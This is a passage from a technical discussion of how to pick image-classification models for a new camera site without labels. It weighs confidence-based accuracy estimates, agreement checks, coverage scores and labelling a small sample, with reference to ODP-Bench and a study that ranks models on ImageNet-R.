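ODP-Bench doesn't report source-validation accuracy, so it can't show how much the unlabelled pictures added. *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) provides one of the few direct comparisons. It ranks 173 ImageNet models and 89 vision-language models on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. The models' average confidence on ImageNet-R had a rank correlation of 0.829 with their accuracy on it. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was a relatively poor guide, partly because the relationship between the two accuracies is different for vision-language models.

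Unlabelled pictures will therefore probably help more than a better source-only statistic when the candidates differ greatly in architecture or pretraining. They should also help when the new site changes the mix of familiar conditions, as in the example with night pictures, because measurements from the old sites can't be used to predict that nights will matter more. The agreement check takes little enough compute to run in any case.

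These criteria are much less useful for choosing between late checkpoints of one run, where the known estimation errors are as large as the differences between checkpoints, or when the background starts to indicate the wrong species. In the second case, it is better to label a small sample of the pictures, since a hundred labels are enough to tell a model with 80% accuracy from one with 30%. If the model must be on the device before the camera is installed, only source data are available.

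I found no direct comparison between these methods and the coverage score, which neither of the 2025 benchmarks includes. Liu and colleagues' correlations are across checkpoints from one run, while ODP-Bench's are across separately trained networks, so comparing the two sets of figures would be misleading. A direct test could evaluate the same checkpoints with the coverage score, ATC and ALine-D. It could also include a version of the coverage score that uses the new pictures, by averaging Liu and colleagues' detection score over them to measure how often they put neurons in states that the training data rarely reached.
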